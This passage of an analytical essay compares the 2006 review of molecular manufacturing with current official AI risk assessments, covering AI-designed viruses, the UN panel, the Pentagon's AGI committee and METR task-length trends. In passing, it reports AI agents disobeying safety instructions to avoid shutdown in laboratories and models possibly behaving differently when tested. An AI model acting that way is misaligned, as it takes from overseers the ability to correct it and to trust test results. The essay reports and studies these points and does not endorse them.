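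Stating conditions helps only if people can tell when the conditions have changed. The earlier committee limited its verdict to "existing materials" without naming the property of the materials that mattered. The verdict was wrong even with that qualification, since von Ohain had built his engines from materials that existed in the 1930s. The 2006 committee could have used the condition that someone must find a set of positioned reactions that build a stiff solid, and any chemist would know what evidence to look for.

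Only the quantum committee named its milestones in advance, so readers can already judge part of its work. They should do so cautiously, because Martinis helped choose a milestone that his own team was about to attempt. The 2006 committee asked for "proof-of-principle" studies. If it had named a specific one, such as removing a hydrogen atom from diamond and putting carbon in its place, a later reviewer could have quickly checked whether anyone had done it.

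Scheduling follow-up reviews does not always help. The British academies asked for two, but these did not advance the question of molecular manufacturing because the academies had given the reviewers nothing to look for. The National Academy of Sciences' uranium committee revisited its subject twice within six months of its first report, and its work improved a great deal. It had new measurements each time, and Vannevar Bush was impatient for the answer.

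MAUD is a bigger problem for the list. Its members named no markers and did not plan to revisit the question, yet they produced the most consequential verdict of the five. One explanation is that a committee can do without these features when its evidence is good enough to support a plain yes. If so, the evidence matters more than the committee's procedure. The 2006 committee could have had all five features and still lacked a single experiment on the central reaction. It would have given Congress a better account of what it did not know, which would have been useful, but it could not have given the kind of answer that MAUD did.

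Five cases can't settle how much each feature matters. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers at most five of those combinations. Two of the cases concern the same technology, and nobody yet knows whether those two verdicts were right. The features also come from these cases, so it is no surprise that they fit fairly well.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because people remember the 1940 committee for being embarrassing and MAUD for being right, but mostly forget committees that confidently endorsed machines that were never built. In 1948 a group meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that nuclear-powered aircraft were feasible, at a cost of about a billion dollars over 15 years. The government spent about that much, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power.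 A fair test would take every feasibility study the NRC published over several decades and have people score the features of each one before they learned what became of the technology.

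## What does the review suggest for official judgments of AI risk?

Few publications compare the 2006 review with official work on AI, and hardly anyone seems to have cited its finding as a precedent. The looser comparison between molecular manufacturing and AI, which Brad Sherman made in the House in 2003, is more common, but it appears mostly in blog posts and online discussions.

Some people use the review to discount warnings about AI. Enthusiasts in the 1980s and 1990s expected nanotechnology to change everyone's life, much as people now expect AI to, but the desktop factories never arrived. Others use it to warn against writing off a technology. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, also disappointed people for decades, until computers became fast enough to train large ones. Molecular manufacturing might likewise become possible with better tools.

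*For FAI*, a post on an online forum, tried to separate AI risk from molecular manufacturing. In some stories about an AI catastrophe, a machine far cleverer than any human invents molecular manufacturing and uses it to overpower people. The writer thought programmable replicators less likely than human-level AI, and suspected that people added them only to make the story sound more plausible. Adding them actually makes the story less likely. If such an AI has a 50 percent chance of appearing, and a 20 percent chance of then making molecular manufacturing work, the chance of both is 10 percent. A reader who finds the nanotechnology absurd may also dismiss the AI danger, which doesn't depend on it.

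The 2006 finding gives little support either to people who discount AI risk or to people who want to raise the alarm. The committee found no error in Drexler's physics but declined to predict how his machines would perform, and nobody has yet shown whether they can be built. Because the case is unsettled, it can't show whether warnings are usually right. It is more useful as an example of what happens when officials ask experts about something the experts cannot measure, a problem several official bodies now face with AI.

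### How official bodies word their judgments

The countries that attended an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 commissioned a series of reports on the science of AI safety. The second full report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes.

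The NRC's committee tried to agree on one text in 2006. Bengio's group was more willing to report disagreement, for instance over how much AI will affect jobs, according to Computer Weekly. The group also gave a range of plausible paths for AI progress between now and 2030. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, it said progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically".

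That range covers almost every possible outcome, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. Still, the experts named things that might slow progress, including shortages of energy, good data and chips, and a reader can watch for those. They also projected that if the existing pace held, AI systems would be able by 2030 to finish well-defined software tasks that take human engineers several days.

The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies the narrower question of whether AI tools for biology make biological weapons easier to develop. Their report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), split the question into three tasks. It found that existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, that they might predict some features that make an existing germ more harmful, and that no available tool could "currently" design a virus from scratch.

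The committee's main reason was a lack of data. AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Nobody had a comparable collection linking the genetic sequences of viruses to how the viruses behave. How easily a virus spreads also depends on its host and on many of its own features at once. This explanation was more useful than anything the 2006 committee wrote about molecular manufacturing, because it identified an obstacle that others could check on.

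Six months later, a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that it had used AI to design working viruses. The team first announced the result on 17 September 2025, before other scientists had reviewed the work (Science News, *AI generated its first working genome*). The reviewed paper, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, appeared in *Science* in August 2026. The team took Evo, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, and trained it further on a well-studied virus that infects only bacteria and on some 15,000 of its relatives. Evo then produced 700,000 candidate genomes, according to The New York Times (2026). The researchers made 285 of them, and 16 were working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus.

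Whether this overturned the committee's finding depends on which sentence you read. The formal conclusion in the National Academies chapter on design, that AI tools could not be used to design and build agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential", still stands. The new viruses cannot infect people, and the team had kept viruses of humans, animals, plants and fungi out of the training data.

The shorter sentence in the summary has held up less well. In its defense, Evo had a natural virus to copy from, and Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who had no part in the work, told The New York Times that the viruses were not radically new. *From prompts to genomes*, a scholarly article, similarly distinguishes between generating a genome from known sequences and designing one to a specification. But someone who had read only the summary would surely have been surprised in September. The committee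 had judged that *protein* design models were far from being able to build a reproducing virus, and the Arc Institute team designed reproducing viruses with a model trained on DNA.

The UN set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from every region. They serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* explains. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's abilities. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so any agreement between it and the International AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than it looks.

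dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists together several kinds of warning from the panel. The panel observes that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks. It projects that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks. It also says there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, meaning that nobody has proved they will. A legislator would need different evidence to check each of these claims.

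Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, instead judges AI models by testing them, sometimes before their release, and repeats the tests as new models appear. Each result applies to one model under stated conditions, so later tests can show whether the danger has grown. The results don't establish how a model would behave outside the test.

### Who sets the question

The US Congress has also ordered a study of advanced AI, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law. The law required the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse where AI is heading, what America's adversaries might do with it, and how commanders can keep the ability to override it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

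The wording changed on the way to becoming law, as it did in 2003. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced that July, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The committee's final name is vaguer, but it still has to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and study the technologies that could lead to them. The new name did much less damage than the 2003 swap of "molecular manufacturing" for "molecular self-assembly", which changed the subject.

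Congress did repeat one mistake from the House clause of 2003 by not defining artificial general intelligence in section 1535. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses IBM's definition, which is AI that can match or exceed human abilities at any task. Other people use much less demanding definitions. The Pentagon's committee could therefore conclude that such systems are close or far away depending on the definition it chose, even if everyone agreed about the evidence.

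The membership is a bigger concern. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of the other named members are senior officers and officials. The law reserves no seat for an outside scientist, though the secretary may add people from "innovation centers". Many of the AI provisions in the same law are meant to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, according to the legal analysts Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. So the members will be judging a technology that their department wants to adopt. This is a sensible way to write a plan, but Congress shouldn't treat the result as an independent assessment.

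Keeping interested parties off a committee often excludes the people who know the most. The National Academies list of members shows that Lynda Stuart, one of the two chairs of the committee on AI and biology, came from the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Researchers there make some of the tools that the committee was judging. You might worry that she would play down the dangers, but the 2006 committee had nobody who had designed molecular machines, and it never said which of Drexler's reactions were doubtful.

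The problem is worse with AI because companies own the most capable models, and nobody can test an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards without the developer's help. A government that refused to deal with the companies would lose most of the evidence. It makes more sense to let the companies supply evidence while someone else writes the question, and to require the drafters to explain any change to the question in public, which nobody had to do in 2003.

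The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, will show how hard this is. It would require companies that train the most powerful models to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes no opponent of independent review, and reports that Representative Sam Liccardo of California sees support for outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates. Each side may expect to influence what the auditors check. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it in November to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.

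### When "nobody knows" sounds like "no"

The 2006 committee's phrase "cannot be reliably predicted" was easy to take as a rejection, and at least one publication read the Academies' 2025 finding in a similar way. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter on technology and policy, called the report a "reality check" and concluded that AI's biological risks are "often overstated in comparison to its limitations". The 2025 committee had described the tools of the day and asked the government to keep reassessing them. The newsletter was right that there were serious obstacles, and it mentioned that the limits applied "today", but it still drew a general lesson. The Arc Institute's viruses appeared later the same year.

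People can also make the opposite mistake, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did when it read the 2006 finding as a reason for urgency. They could misread the UN panel's report in a similar way. At its launch, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as its abilities increase. This is true, but the same could be said of many other things, and it would be true whether the chance were one in three or one in a million. A committee that worries only about sounding dismissive will frighten people by telling them what it doesn't know.

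Careful wording can help prevent both mistakes. The Academies' formal conclusion was specific about which viruses it covered and what was missing, and it held up. The summary, which is the part busy people read, was shorter and broader. Similarly, the 2006 review included its advice about funding in chapter 5 but not in the summary. Whoever writes the summary probably has more influence on how a government understands the finding than the rest of the committee combined.

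### Waiting for a demonstration

The 2006 committee wanted research money to go to investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was a reasonable rule for a technology people hoped to build. If nobody managed a demonstration, the public lost a possible benefit and some time.

The same rule works badly for some dangers. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports that the UN panel calls the problem an "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the important decisions. Testers can use a simulation to find out, at little risk, whether a model can break into a computer. But some people claim that a future AI system could permanently escape human control, and a full demonstration of that would require the disaster to happen.

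Officials still have reason to ask for demonstrations. Anyone can describe a catastrophe, and without some demand for evidence a government would have to take every description equally seriously. A government that acted on the fear of grey goo in 2003 might have restricted ordinary chemistry and microscopy to prevent replicators that nobody could design. More than twenty years later there are still no such replicators, and the restrictions would have prevented a good deal of useful research.

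Researchers can sometimes get around the problem with a harmless substitute. The Arc Institute team used viruses that attack only bacteria to show that AI can write a working viral genome. According to the UN panel, AI systems in laboratory settings have also violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Each result is evidence about one step of a larger danger, as the Osaka group's silicon experiment was evidence about one step of molecular manufacturing. Like that experiment, they leave open how far the result extends. The New York Times pointed out that scientists will need more experiments to find out whether Evo, the team's AI model, does as well with other groups of viruses, and disobedience in a laboratory does not show that a system could get away with it elsewhere.

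The Academies' 2025 committee proposed an "if-then" strategy for preparing without waiting for proof or acting on guesses. The government would decide in advance which developments to watch for and how to respond to each. Because AI models for biology need large collections of data, a new collection could serve as an early warning. For example, if scientists gathered good data linking viral sequences to severity of disease, officials would check whether models trained on it could predict how dangerous a virus was. If a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to reproduce, officials would assess the risk of weapons.

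The Arc Institute's result came close to that last trigger, though whether one success in 18 counts as "predictably" is debatable. It also exposed a weakness in the plan, which depends on somebody being ready to do the "then" part. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The New York Times that experts have no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus designed by an AI model. The National Institutes of Health had introduced a policy on high-risk research the week before, but it does not prohibit work done only on computers unless the work involves "an entity of concern", a phrase that is hard to apply to a virus that, unlike smallpox, has never existed.

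### How quickly a finding ages

Nearly three years passed between the signing of the 2003 Act and the release of the 2006 report. The delay did little harm because nobody came close to building a molecular factory in the meantime.

AI is advancing much faster. Only six months after the Academies published their sentence about designing viruses, the Arc Institute's announcement put it in doubt. A committee that began work in March 2026 and took as long as the NRC did would report in early 2029.

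An estimate from the AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of how outdated such a report would be. In May 2026 the institute used figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to estimate that the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling about every 4.2 months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, task length would double about eight times in 34 months, so a model at the end of the study could handle tasks more than 250 times as long as a model at the start. It would double about three times even in the 13 months between the law's passage and the due date for the Pentagon committee's report. These figures assume that the trend continues, which the International AI Safety Report did not take for granted.

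That report is also becoming outdated. In February 2026, it described a trend pointing to software tasks of several days by 2030. By May, METR was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR's headline figure requires the model to succeed only half the time, which is a lenient standard, so the projection for 2030 had not already come true, but after three months it was starting to look slow.

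The natural answer is to repeat a study often, and some official bodies do. The UN panel plans to publish an annual report and short briefs on fast-moving issues. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027. Congress, by contrast, asked the Pentagon's committee to meet at least every three months but report only once, and the law requiring the committee expires at the end of 2027.

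Frequent reports also have drawbacks. They take up the time of a fairly small number of experts, and a panel that has to say something new every year may end up following the news. Measurements can become outdated too. METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks of that length, so the best-known measure stopped being useful just as the models became most interesting. Some judgments, however, last for years. The 2006 finding about Drexler's machines is still roughly correct after twenty years, partly because so little has happened to test it.

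Some members of Congress want quicker responses than a study can provide. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties, that intends to help work out what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* covers a proposal for a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but would have no power to regulate. Such investigators would have facts that the 2006 committee lacked, but only after the damage had occurred.

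### What tests can reach

All of these comparisons are limited because AI systems exist and Drexler's factory does not. Anyone with access to an AI model can give it a task, observe the result, and repeat the test with the next model.

Testers can check even demanding claims about an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent completes *n* tasks without breaking its instructions. If its true rate of violations is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean tasks give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and three million give the same confidence that it is below one in a million. If each task took ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish three million in three weeks. Drexler's supporters can't test their claims this way, because nobody has even one working tool to copy.

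However, the calculation depends on the test tasks resembling the real ones. An agent may meet situations that no tester anticipated, and it may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The UN panel's co-chair spoke of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, which would make a clean record misleading.

Tests therefore settle some parts of the usual claims about AI risk and leave others open.

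| Claim | What tests can show now | What still rests on extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make cyberattacks easier | How often each model succeeds against simulated networks | How much damage attackers would do against real defenders |
| AI could help someone make a dangerous virus | Whether models can write working genomes for harmless viruses | Whether the same methods would work for viruses that infect people |
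| AI agents will disobey people | How often they do so in a laboratory | Whether more capable agents could do it without anyone stopping them |
| AI will speed up its own development | How well current models do research tasks | Whether progress would accelerate greatly or run into shortages of chips, data and energy |
| AI will replace many workers | Which tasks models can already do | How employers and governments will respond |

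Some of the extrapolations are much longer than others. The 2019 committee on quantum computers was willing to extrapolate over a few orders of magnitude. Going from software tasks that take two days to tasks that take a month is a modest step by that standard, a factor of about ten, or a little over three doublings. Observers will probably know within a year or two whether it has happened.

The claim that people will lose control of AI for good depends partly on what the systems would be trying to do, whether their makers could tell, and how well people could fight back, and nobody has a measure of any of these that can be extrapolated. This part of the argument about AI most resembles Drexler's case in 2005. He could point to single atoms that researchers had moved and to calculations for a whole factory, with very little in between. People who worry about losing control can point to agents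 that disobeyed in laboratories, but there is also a large gap between that evidence and their conclusion. They have one advantage over Drexler. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building more capable AI systems, which nobody ever did for molecular factories, so evidence about AI will keep arriving whether or not an official committee asks for it.
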